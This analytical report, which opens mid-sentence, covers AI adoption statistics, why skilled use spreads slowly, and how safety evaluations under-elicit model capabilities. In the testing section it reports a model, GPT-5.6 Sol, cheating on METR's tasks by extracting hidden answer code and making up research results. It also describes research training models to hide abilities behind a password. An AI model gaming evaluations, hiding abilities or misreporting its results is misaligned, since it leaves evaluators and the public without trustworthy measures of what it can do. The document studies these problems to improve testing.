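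The share rose 4.5 points in the 36 weeks to late July and another 2.8 points in the ten weeks after that. Adoption may have sped up over the summer, though a single survey can easily be off by a point.

Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the survey question has changed. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it broadened the question to any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes was about 12% in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026, but those answers were to different questions. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and added a note giving the old name. The first survey with the new wording gave a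 slightly lower figure, 24.2%, but the difference could easily be chance.

Neither ChatGPT's weekly total nor the Census series measures how much people do with AI. Someone who asks for one recipe a week is a weekly user, and a firm can truthfully answer yes if one employee tried a chatbot once. Three other sources give some idea of how deeply people use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its programme for small businesses, as The Tribune reported in *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* and *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (both 2026). The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, took a figure from the year-end summaries that OpenAI gave ChatGPT users.

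| Group | How many use AI | How deeply |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% | Executives average 1.5 hours a week |
| Small businesses in the Goldman Sachs programme | 86% | Of those that use AI, 18% have fully integrated it into their core operations and 18% use agents |
| ChatGPT users in 2025 | 800 million a week by October | 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in the year |

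The 69% is far above the Census figure for the same months. Yotzov and colleagues covered other countries and asked a different question, and their sample may contain more large firms. The small businesses are also unusual, because their owners had chosen to take a business course.

Nine in ten of the executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. That follows almost directly from how little they use it. If AI halves the time a job takes, an hour and a half of use a week replaces three hours of work, saving 1.5 hours, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Most employees probably save less, and some of the time saved goes to checking the output.

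Evans divides 1,000 messages by the days in a year, gets fewer than three a day, and concludes that ChatGPT's usage is "a mile wide but an inch deep". He is probably right about the typical user, but his calculation makes use look lighter than it is. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 800 million by the following October, so more than half of those users had joined during the year. Someone who joined in September and sent 900 messages by the end of December would count as a light user, despite averaging more than seven a day.

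Newcomers can also lower average depth even when nobody is using AI less. Suppose 100 people each do ten tasks a week with a chatbot. A year later they do 12 each, but another 100 people have joined who do two each, so the average has fallen from ten to seven. Something similar happened with Claude between November 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic found that personal requests rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on its website, partly because more casual users were signing up. The average wage of workers who normally do the tasks people brought to Claude fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90, partly because of these new users and partly because programmers moved their work to other Claude products.

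### States converge and countries drift apart

Anthropic compares places by dividing each place's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* reports that, in data from June 2026, Australia had the highest score of 121 countries at 6.40. Brazil scored 0.96 and Haiti 0.14, so use per working-age person was about 46 times as high in Australia as in Haiti.

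Within the United States, differences in Claude use between states are shrinking. The top five states' share of use per person fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026. If people in every state used Claude equally, that share would be about 10%, so the excess shrank by about 30%, from 20 percentage points to 14.

Anthropic first estimated that states would reach roughly equal use in two to five years, but revised this to five to nine after the February data. These estimates project a short trend far ahead, so a small change in pace moves the date by years. The date also depends on what counts as roughly equal, because an excess that kept falling by 30% every six months would never reach zero. After two and a half years, it would still be above 2 points.

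Across countries, by contrast, use has become more concentrated. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of the total in February, up from 45% in the previous edition of Anthropic's index. If use were equal across some 120 countries, any 20 would account for about 17%. In an earlier edition, Anthropic warned that the benefits of AI might concentrate in already rich regions and reverse some of the recent convergence in economic growth. It is too early to say that this is happening, because the three-point rise is small and people in poorer countries may be choosing a different company's chatbot.

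People in poorer countries don't necessarily use AI in shallower ways. Estrada (2026) reports in *There’s a ‘mismatch’ between AI’s abilities and the value companies are capturing* that OpenAI found Pakistan and Vietnam among the heaviest users of agentic tools, at more than twice the average rate. If that rate is per user, one reason may be that AI has spread less widely there. Anthropic found that technical early adopters still dominate its user base in poorer countries, whereas in richer ones people who want sports scores and recipes have joined them. Pakistan's rate may fall as more people there start using AI, which would be a sign of progress.

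### Electric motors and the J-curve

AI has spread quickly by historical standards. Personal computers took 20 years after 1981 to reach most American homes, and power companies took more than 30 to connect farm households, according to Dataconomy (2025), which took the figures from an Anthropic report. The internet took about five years to reach the adoption level that generative AI reached in two. But farms had to wait for power lines, while a new ChatGPT user already has a phone and an internet connection and pays nothing. These comparisons also count everyone who has a technology, so they are little help in judging how well people use it.

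Electricity in factories is a better comparison for that. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David tried to explain why computers had done little for measured productivity. He pointed out that factory owners at first often replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines. This saved some fuel, but the larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the building around the flow of work. American manufacturers didn't see a large rise in productivity until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

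A worker who pastes paragraphs into a chat window and copies the answers back is using AI rather like the way factories used the large motor. But factory owners had good reason to keep an old building until it wore out, while an office can change its procedures without rebuilding. The forty-year delay is therefore a poor forecast of how long AI will take, though the reason for the delay may still apply.

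Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call a related pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to spend time on training and new procedures, and statisticians mostly don't count the results as output. Suppose ten employees produce 100 units a month. If two of them spend a year redesigning the work, output falls to 80 and productivity appears to drop by 20%, even though the firm is building something valuable. If the redesign later lets all ten produce 130 units, productivity appears to jump.

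The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study may be at the bottom of such a curve, since they report almost no effect so far but expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Overly optimistic executives would give the same answers, though. Evidence that firms are redesigning their work would distinguish the two explanations, but only 15% of the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey said they had fully integrated AI.

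Anthropic is further along. Wilmers and colleagues report that its employees now do a lot of "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to track them. Its hiring managers now give more weight to judgement and autonomy and less to technical expertise. Junior technical jobs also make up a smaller share of vacancies than before.

### How a gap persists while everyone learns

People can keep learning and still stay just as far behind. If the best models improve by r points a year, and a person's idea of what AI can do is L years old, then

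gap = r × L

Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a year-old impression is about 15 points out of date. In the example below, the starting score is invented, and everyone learns about each new model exactly a year after it comes out.

| | Best model | Typical user's impression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| In one year | 165 | 150 | 15 |
| In two years | 180 | 165 | 15 |

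The typical user learns as much each year as developers add, so the gap stays the same. It narrows only if users' lag shortens or progress slows. If progress doubled to 30 points a year, the lag would have to shrink to six months to keep the gap at 15 points.

When someone stops trying new models, their impression of what models can do becomes more outdated over time. If the bookkeeper had tried GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025 and then given up, her impression would have been 17 points out of date when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. A person who tries the newest model once a year is never more than 15 points behind and averages about half that. People who use a weaker free model are already behind when they try it, and the lag adds to that gap.

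Researchers lag too. The median gap of 10.45 points in *Frontier Lag* is about eight months of progress at this rate.

The gap can stay constant as a ratio while growing in hours. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, as METR reported, someone whose knowledge is a year out of date always underestimates that length by a factor of about 3.3. If the best systems can do one-hour tasks, she is wrong by around 40 minutes, and if they can do ten-hour tasks, by around seven hours.

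The formula describes the age of people's knowledge. It can't show whether newer models are any better at those people's tasks, and answers to the bookkeeper's tax questions may have improved very little despite those 17 points.

### Four explanations of slow spread

People disagree about why the lag lasts as long as it does and whether it is the main problem. The four common explanations overlap but lead to different predictions.

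| Explanation | What should deepen use | Where use should be deepest now |
|---|---|---|
| Users lack skill | Training and practice | Among experienced users of any product |
| Products are weak | Better products, even with the same model | Wherever a product fits the job |
| Organisations change slowly and models are unreliable | Time, new procedures and fewer errors | Among individuals and start-ups, and where mistakes are cheap |
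| Models lack important abilities | New kinds of model | Where everything the job requires is written down |

OpenAI executives have argued most prominently that the obstacle is how people use AI. The company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told a conference in February 2026 that workers give AI tasks that are either too small, such as using a chatbot as a search engine, or too big, such as solving billion-dollar problems (Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026)). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that models can do far more than most people experience day to day. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* noted that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had recently made a similar argument.

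Both companies benefit if people believe this. A disappointed customer who blames herself may take a course and keep her subscription, and an investor who thinks the models are already good enough needn't worry about how long the next one will take. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was considering plans costing up to $20,000 a month, which would be hard to justify without much better agents. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote about the overhang within days of telling an interviewer that a stock market listing was "a question of when", as Estrada reports.

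Some evidence supports the skill explanation. Heavy ChatGPT users use far more reasoning than others on the same plan, and in the Goldman Sachs survey 77% of owners said more training and resources would help. But it is easy to agree that training would help, and heavy users may just have more suitable work. If skill were the main obstacle, practice should also give experienced Claude users a larger advantage over newcomers than the small one they have.

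OpenAI's own figures are also in tension with Chatterji's complaint about search. The Free Press Journal reports that Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, put its search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's volume and said users had moved over the past year towards looking up people, places and products. OpenAI didn't say how it made the comparison. Much of ChatGPT's recent growth has come from people looking things up, probably because it does this well enough to be worth using every day, rather than because they are using it badly.

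### Are the products at fault?

Evans thinks OpenAI talks about a gap to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks product-market fit, meaning that it doesn't meet a need well enough for people to keep coming back. In early 2026 he pointed out that most of its users had not made it a daily habit. When someone can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week, he thinks the empty text box is at least as likely to be the reason as a weak model, so a better model may not help. Simo has argued for giving more people the strongest models, and Evans sees OpenAI's move into advertising as partly a way to pay for that.

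The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a related complaint in July 2024, which Willison quotes. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had concentrated on models and neglected products, so OpenAI took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT and eight to release an Android one. He said Google and Microsoft had pushed AI into everything without considering which products would benefit. He thought the companies were already starting to change.

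The best test of this explanation is to hold the model constant and change the product. In its June report, Anthropic compared Claude Code with its ordinary chat product and Cowork, another product for longer tasks. Claude rated how much each user had left it to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of work. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

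Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's strongest models far more often, but that doesn't explain the result, because a 0.26-point difference remained among sessions that all used Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. However, people weren't randomly assigned, and someone who opens a coding agent to write a blog post is probably already a more confident user. Delegating more also doesn't necessarily mean getting better results.

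The jump in the use of reasoning after GPT-5 came out supports the product explanation more clearly, because subscribers can't have learned much in a few days. But the output of early Claude Code users rose sharply when the product they were already using got a better model. Evans may well be right about people who can't think what to ask, but programmers already had plenty of work to give a model once it was good enough to do it.

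The skill and product explanations are harder to separate than their supporters suggest. If most customers give a chatbot tasks of the wrong size, the company could teach a billion people to choose better or design a product that breaks up oversized tasks. Semafor called Chatterji's remarks an admission that might hurt OpenAI later, and compared the situation to Betamax, the video format that lost despite its better technology.

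### Organisations and reliability

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people, firms and institutions adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability (what a system can do on a good try) from reliability (whether it does so every time).

Errors limit how much work an agent saves, because someone has to check for them. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices and gets 90 right. Unless the company can tell which ten are wrong, someone has to check all 100. The same is true if a better agent gets 99 right. The company can skip most of the checking only when errors are rare enough to tolerate. Models could therefore improve for years with little visible effect on how the company works, and then its work could change suddenly.

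The Census figures are a poor test of the claim about slow organisations, because a large firm has more chances to count as a user. Willison calculated that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. This seems to contradict the claim, since large firms have more layers of management. But if each team of ten has a 5% chance of using AI, a firm with 25 independent teams has a 72% chance of counting as a user, compared with 5% for a firm with one team, even though people in both are equally likely to use it.

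Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave more direct evidence in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a developer can set up Claude Code in minutes and that it works the same way at a start-up as at a food company. Yet start-ups adopt such tools many months earlier, because a large company's legal, security and compliance staff have to approve them first. Its leaders then have to decide that $50 million is worth spending and explain to the managers below them how 3,000 developers will start using the product. Both kinds of company can buy the same model, so a limit in the model's abilities can't explain why large companies are slower.

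Anthropic's experience suggests that a lack of time limits how much people use chat models, even when they don't need persuading. Its staff have the newest models and plenty of practice, but Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck there. More training in prompting wouldn't give staff more time to read what their agents produce.

### Learning on the job

Patel told Amodei that diffusion, the economist's word for the spread of a technology, is "cope", an excuse people use when a model can't do something. He compared AI with a new employee. An AI can read a company's documents in minutes, its copies can share knowledge, and a firm that has tested one copy knows what to expect from the next. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet companies do it constantly and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. He argued that difficulty in getting started therefore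 can't be what keeps them from using AI instead.

Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. He has tried for years to build AI tools for jobs that involve only text, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rated the models' work on these jobs about seven out of ten, but he can't coach them to improve as he would an employee, so he still hires people.

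Amodei replied that models may not need to learn this way. A programmer might take six months to understand a large code base, but a model can read the code at the start of each job, and unfamiliarity with the code isn't among the main complaints he hears about Claude Code. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. Patel's point fits the uneven progress described earlier, but code being easy to check would also explain it. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff also closed more sales and processed more contracts per person as agents spread, which suggests the gains aren't confined to code. But the company was growing very fast, so rising demand could explain some of the extra sales.

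Patel also brought up METR's first trial, in which developers felt faster but were slower, and asked where the new software was. Amodei said the gains at Anthropic were unambiguous and that the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. METR's developers were confident too, so this is a weak answer. Amodei's better argument was Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Customers don't usually increase their spending that quickly on something useless, though revenue doesn't measure how much they gained.

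The two men disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. Amodei doesn't think current models are already general human-level AI that customers are just slow to adopt, and said everyone in Washington would know if they were. He described two fast exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. He expects them to spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". He also said one thing blocking their use was that they couldn't yet operate an ordinary computer reliably enough. Scores on one test of this had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in about fifteen months.

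Amodei has a commercial interest in the later curve being steep, but his spending suggests he is unsure about its timing. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic commits less to computing than its larger rivals because he thinks even a slight miscalculation could sink the company. For example, a company that bought enough computing for tenfold growth would have twice what it needed if customers' legal reviews took longer than expected and revenue grew only fivefold.

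In 2023, Jack Clark was most struck by how much in the models remained undiscovered. He now puts more weight on whether customers adopt them. He told NPR that models would keep improving very fast but that their spread would be harder than people think (NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026)).

Amodei's strongest argument, that organisations move slowly, explains why a start-up and a food company use the same model differently. Patel's, that models lack some abilities, explains why the same company hands over its coding sooner than its video editing. The two arguments are compatible, but neither shows how much slow organisations or missing abilities hold back the economy as a whole. To find out, researchers would have to give similar firms the same agents and vary the training, the product and the approval process separately.

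A self-employed bookkeeper has no legal department to wait for, so her progress depends mostly on the product and the model. OpenAI's newest attempt to help users like her is Dots, an agent it launched in September and extended to Plus subscribers in December. Dots has its own virtual computer, connects to thousands of other services and uses past conversations to remember a user's preferences, dpa-AFX reports. It might remember that her client changed his accounting year, so she wouldn't have to type it again. Patel would want to know whether six months of her corrections had also made it better at bookkeeping.

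## What follows for safety testing and public decisions?

A country becomes more productive only when many people learn to use AI well, so the slow spread of skilled use delays those gains. It may not delay serious harm, because one skilled person may be enough to carry out a serious cyberattack. Developers therefore test models for dangerous abilities before release. These tests have to estimate what the most capable misuser could get from a model, which may be far more than the bookkeeper gets.

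### What a failed test shows

If a model fails such a test, the evaluators know only that it failed with their prompts, tools and computing budget. Someone else may find a method that works. Even with the same method, a short run of failures doesn't rule out occasional success. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network on 5% of its attempts. If evaluators try it 20 times, there is a 36% chance that every attempt fails. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 99% chance of getting in at least once, unless a failed attempt gets him caught first.

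The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much the token budget matters. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks, in the time a skilled person would need, that the best models complete at least 80% of the time. That length was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. AISI calls a score a "lower bound" if it is still rising when the test stops.

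A small budget can also make progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI found that the trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the same increase applied to its earlier estimate that task length doubles every 4.7 months, the doubling time would fall to about three months.

More computing doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget. AISI thinks more computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), who report these findings in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, caution that a score can also stop rising because of the test itself, for example if it limits the number of steps or handles long records badly.

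In the cyber tests, the model received feedback on whether it had succeeded and could try again if it hadn't. That is realistic for an attacker, who can usually see whether he has got into a network, but not for a patient asking for a diagnosis. The same kind of test can therefore underestimate how much a model helps someone determined to misuse it and overestimate how much it helps an ordinary user.

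A score can also be too high because the model cheated. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR also estimated the length of tasks that Sol could complete half the time, but the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

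| Cheating attempts | Estimated task length | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend when it concluded that Sol probably couldn't fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement rather than a result of the test.

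### How evaluators respond

The most direct response is for testers to try harder to find out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that includes giving models tools, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of a model criticise each other. Researchers start from a baseline, run a pilot and record methods that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them. METR's guidelines are similar, according to PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, a machine-written summary. Evaluators first make a basic effort, then judge which of the remaining failures would be easy to fix with more work. METR also warns that evaluators can overestimate a model if they mistake real failures for ones that are easy to fix.

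Evaluators usually can't tell how much of a model's ability they have missed, because nobody knows the best it could do. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They knew the ability was there, so they could compare techniques for bringing it out. But an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one nobody has noticed.

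Trying harder also costs money, and AISI points out that evaluators with too large a budget waste some of it on tokens that achieve nothing. It mentions a measure proposed by the security company Irregular, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If 100 attempts cost $50 each and two succeed, each success costs $2,500. That might deter a bored teenager but not a gang that expects to steal a million dollars, so the right budget depends on which attackers the evaluators are worried about.

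The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns much of this into written commitments. It sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what relevant misusers could manage and gives the model the tools it is likely to have in real products. It says that at least 20 working days is enough time for most of these evaluations, but the earlier comparison of testers with users showed that competent testing can miss a great deal in four weeks.

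The code therefore also requires a safety margin, partly to account for under-elicitation. Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs special safeguards if it scores 50% on a test of dangerous skills. A new model scores 35%, but users of earlier models found methods after release that added up to 20 percentage points. The developer should then treat the new model as if it might score 55%. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and gives no figure, so a developer in a hurry could choose a small one.

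Another safeguard is to release a model in stages. A developer can start with vetted users and learn what they do with the model before admitting more people, while it can still restrict access. It can't restrict access once people have downloaded the model, so the code suggests not offering downloads at first.

Testing should also continue after release. Developers who sign the code agree to monitor how people use their models and to update their risk reports if, for example, a model gets new tools or more computing time, or if evaluation methods improve materially. For their most capable models, they agree to update the reports at least every six months, with some exceptions. A new harness that nearly tripled a model's score, as OpenAI's did on ARC-AGI-3, might well be a reason to update early. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework for companies that follow the code, which sets when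 to run new tests during development and deployment.

The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, but not Meta, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Developers who don't sign must still comply with the AI Act in some other way, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

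Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares several developers' reporting with the code's requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, it notes flexible token limits in cyber tests and "pass@5" results in some tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 30% of single attempts would score 83% if its attempts were independent. The higher figure applies to a misuser who can recognise the correct answer among five, but participants in the medical trial could hardly do that.

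System cards can also disclose problems with the tests. According to the trade publication R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5.6 card that the model cheated on some tasks and made up some research results.

Outside evaluators can check some of these claims, but often only under conditions the developer sets. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning and to a version of the model without its usual safeguards, but METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions. But because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, METR warns the public not to rely on its work as formal oversight.

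### Novices, experts and averages

Even a well-elicited score of a model's abilities doesn't show what people can do with the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly gave 77 of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to leading models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone towards set goals, without a teacher or written instructions.

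Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is weak evidence that models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without them, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. These results suggest that the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, but may not have helped at all.

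The trial can't show how much models help experts. Novices may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. An expert could supply the missing knowledge and get much more from the same model. But an expert may also need less help, as the best customer-support workers did.

The result doesn't transfer easily to later models either. Newer models may make fewer mistakes or have tools that handle more of the task, and people are getting more used to chat models. Hong and colleagues say their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

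Even among novices, an average can hide a skilled minority. Suppose one person in 100 uses AI so well that their chance of success at a hard project rises from 5% to 50%, while nobody else gains anything. The average rises only from 5% to 5.45%, which no trial of this size could detect. A group of 77 would also have a 46% chance of including no such person.

The trial also shows that specialists can overestimate AI. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would finish. As the trial went on, the people with models became less convinced that models were helping them, while the people without became more convinced that models would have helped.

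Different decisions therefore need evidence about different users.

| Decision | Whose results matter most | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model without restrictions | The most capable likely misusers | Tests with strong elicitation and a safety margin |
| Whether to offer patients a medical chatbot | Typical patients | Trials with patients |
| Whether to buy agents for a government office | The staff who would use them | A trial on the office's own cases |

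The bookkeeper's experience is good evidence for a decision about her own software, but a free chatbot's wrong answer to her tax question is hardly relevant if she votes on rules for cyberattacks.

### Do decision-makers rely on outdated impressions?

AISI warns that test scores from small budgets can lead decision-makers to underestimate agents. The inference is sensible, but AISI didn't study how decision-makers read the scores. To show that an outdated impression had distorted a decision, researchers would have to find out what an official believed, compare it with what models could do at the time, and show that a better-informed official would have decided differently.

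The other evidence is indirect. *Frontier Lag* shows that legislators who rely on published research will often be reading about old models, but it doesn't show how many do. The opinion surveys covered adults in general, and they suggest that any mistake voters are making is mainly about how fast AI will improve. Such a mistake could matter a good deal for laws that take years to pass, but the surveys don't show that these beliefs affected anyone's vote.

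Some policymakers clearly know that tests can miss capabilities. The EU code, which independent experts wrote and the Commission endorsed, lists both under-elicitation and improvements after the test as reasons for caution. That doesn't show whether officials or members of parliament keep up with current models. Some may be relying on one disappointing chat from 2025, and others may have seen an impressive demonstration and expect too much.

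### The opposite risk

Telling people that AI can do more than they have seen may lead them to trust it with work it does badly. Suppose a minister hears that AI can do 14-hour tasks and decides to let a chatbot draft decisions on benefit claims. AISI's 14-hour figure is for cyber tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens, repeated attempts and a signal when the model succeeded. Even then, the success rate was only 80%. A clerk using an ordinary chatbot would have none of these advantages, and claimants would be harmed by its mistakes.

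Suppose the chatbot drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If staff check every draft and catch 90% of the errors, 10 wrong decisions go out. If they check only a quarter of the drafts because the minister is so enthusiastic about the chatbot, about 78 go out, nearly eight times as many with the same model.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. Someone who has learned that AI improves quickly could reasonably but wrongly assume that the latest model is better at their particular task.

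### Which remedies would help?

The easiest remedy is to attach dates and conditions to claims about what AI can do. "AI can do 14-hour cyber tasks" would become "In 2026, the best models AISI tested completed 14-hour cyber tasks about 80% of the time, with 50 million tokens for each task and feedback on whether they had succeeded." Many newspapers would shorten this sentence, but a reader who saw it in full could tell how old the claim was and why an ordinary chatbot might do worse. McFadyen and colleagues would also have evaluators publish scores across a range of budgets, since low budgets show what is accessible to people with little money and high ones show what a well-funded group could do.

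Under the EU code, developers send their risk reports to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* aims to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding of the most advanced models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce and share evidence about how they develop and use AI internally. This could help the public learn about abilities they can't yet see in any product.

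Public demonstrations are more vivid, but they have the same weakness as the bookkeeper's single try. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, a company that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one success to show. A better demonstration would let the audience choose the tasks and would show every attempt. It should also include many attempts, because people in Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment kept improving their ratings of AI over dozens of questions. Legislators would probably learn more from an afternoon of repeatedly predicting whether a model will succeed and then seeing the result than from a polished ten-minute show.

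Testing with real users gives the best evidence about typical use, and the EU code lists such studies as an example of an evaluation method. But they are slow and expensive. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and only nine people completed the core sequence. Two new models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended, so such trials can't keep up with every release. They are most useful for checking how well quick tests predict what people achieve, so that officials know how far to trust those tests between trials.

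Better defaults, such as GPT-5's automatic reasoning, help people who never read a capability report. Products can also reduce misplaced trust, for instance by linking each claim to its source or running a calculation in a spreadsheet where the user can see it.

But better defaults also help people who want to do harm. If a dangerous ability is hard to bring out, their lack of skill partly protects the public, and a product that needs no skill removes that protection. Under the EU code, a developer that adds new tools or more computing time may have to reassess the risks. If a deliberate change calls for a new assessment, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the change. A developer that reassesses the risks should test the finished product with novices as well as experts, because the old results for novices may no longer apply.
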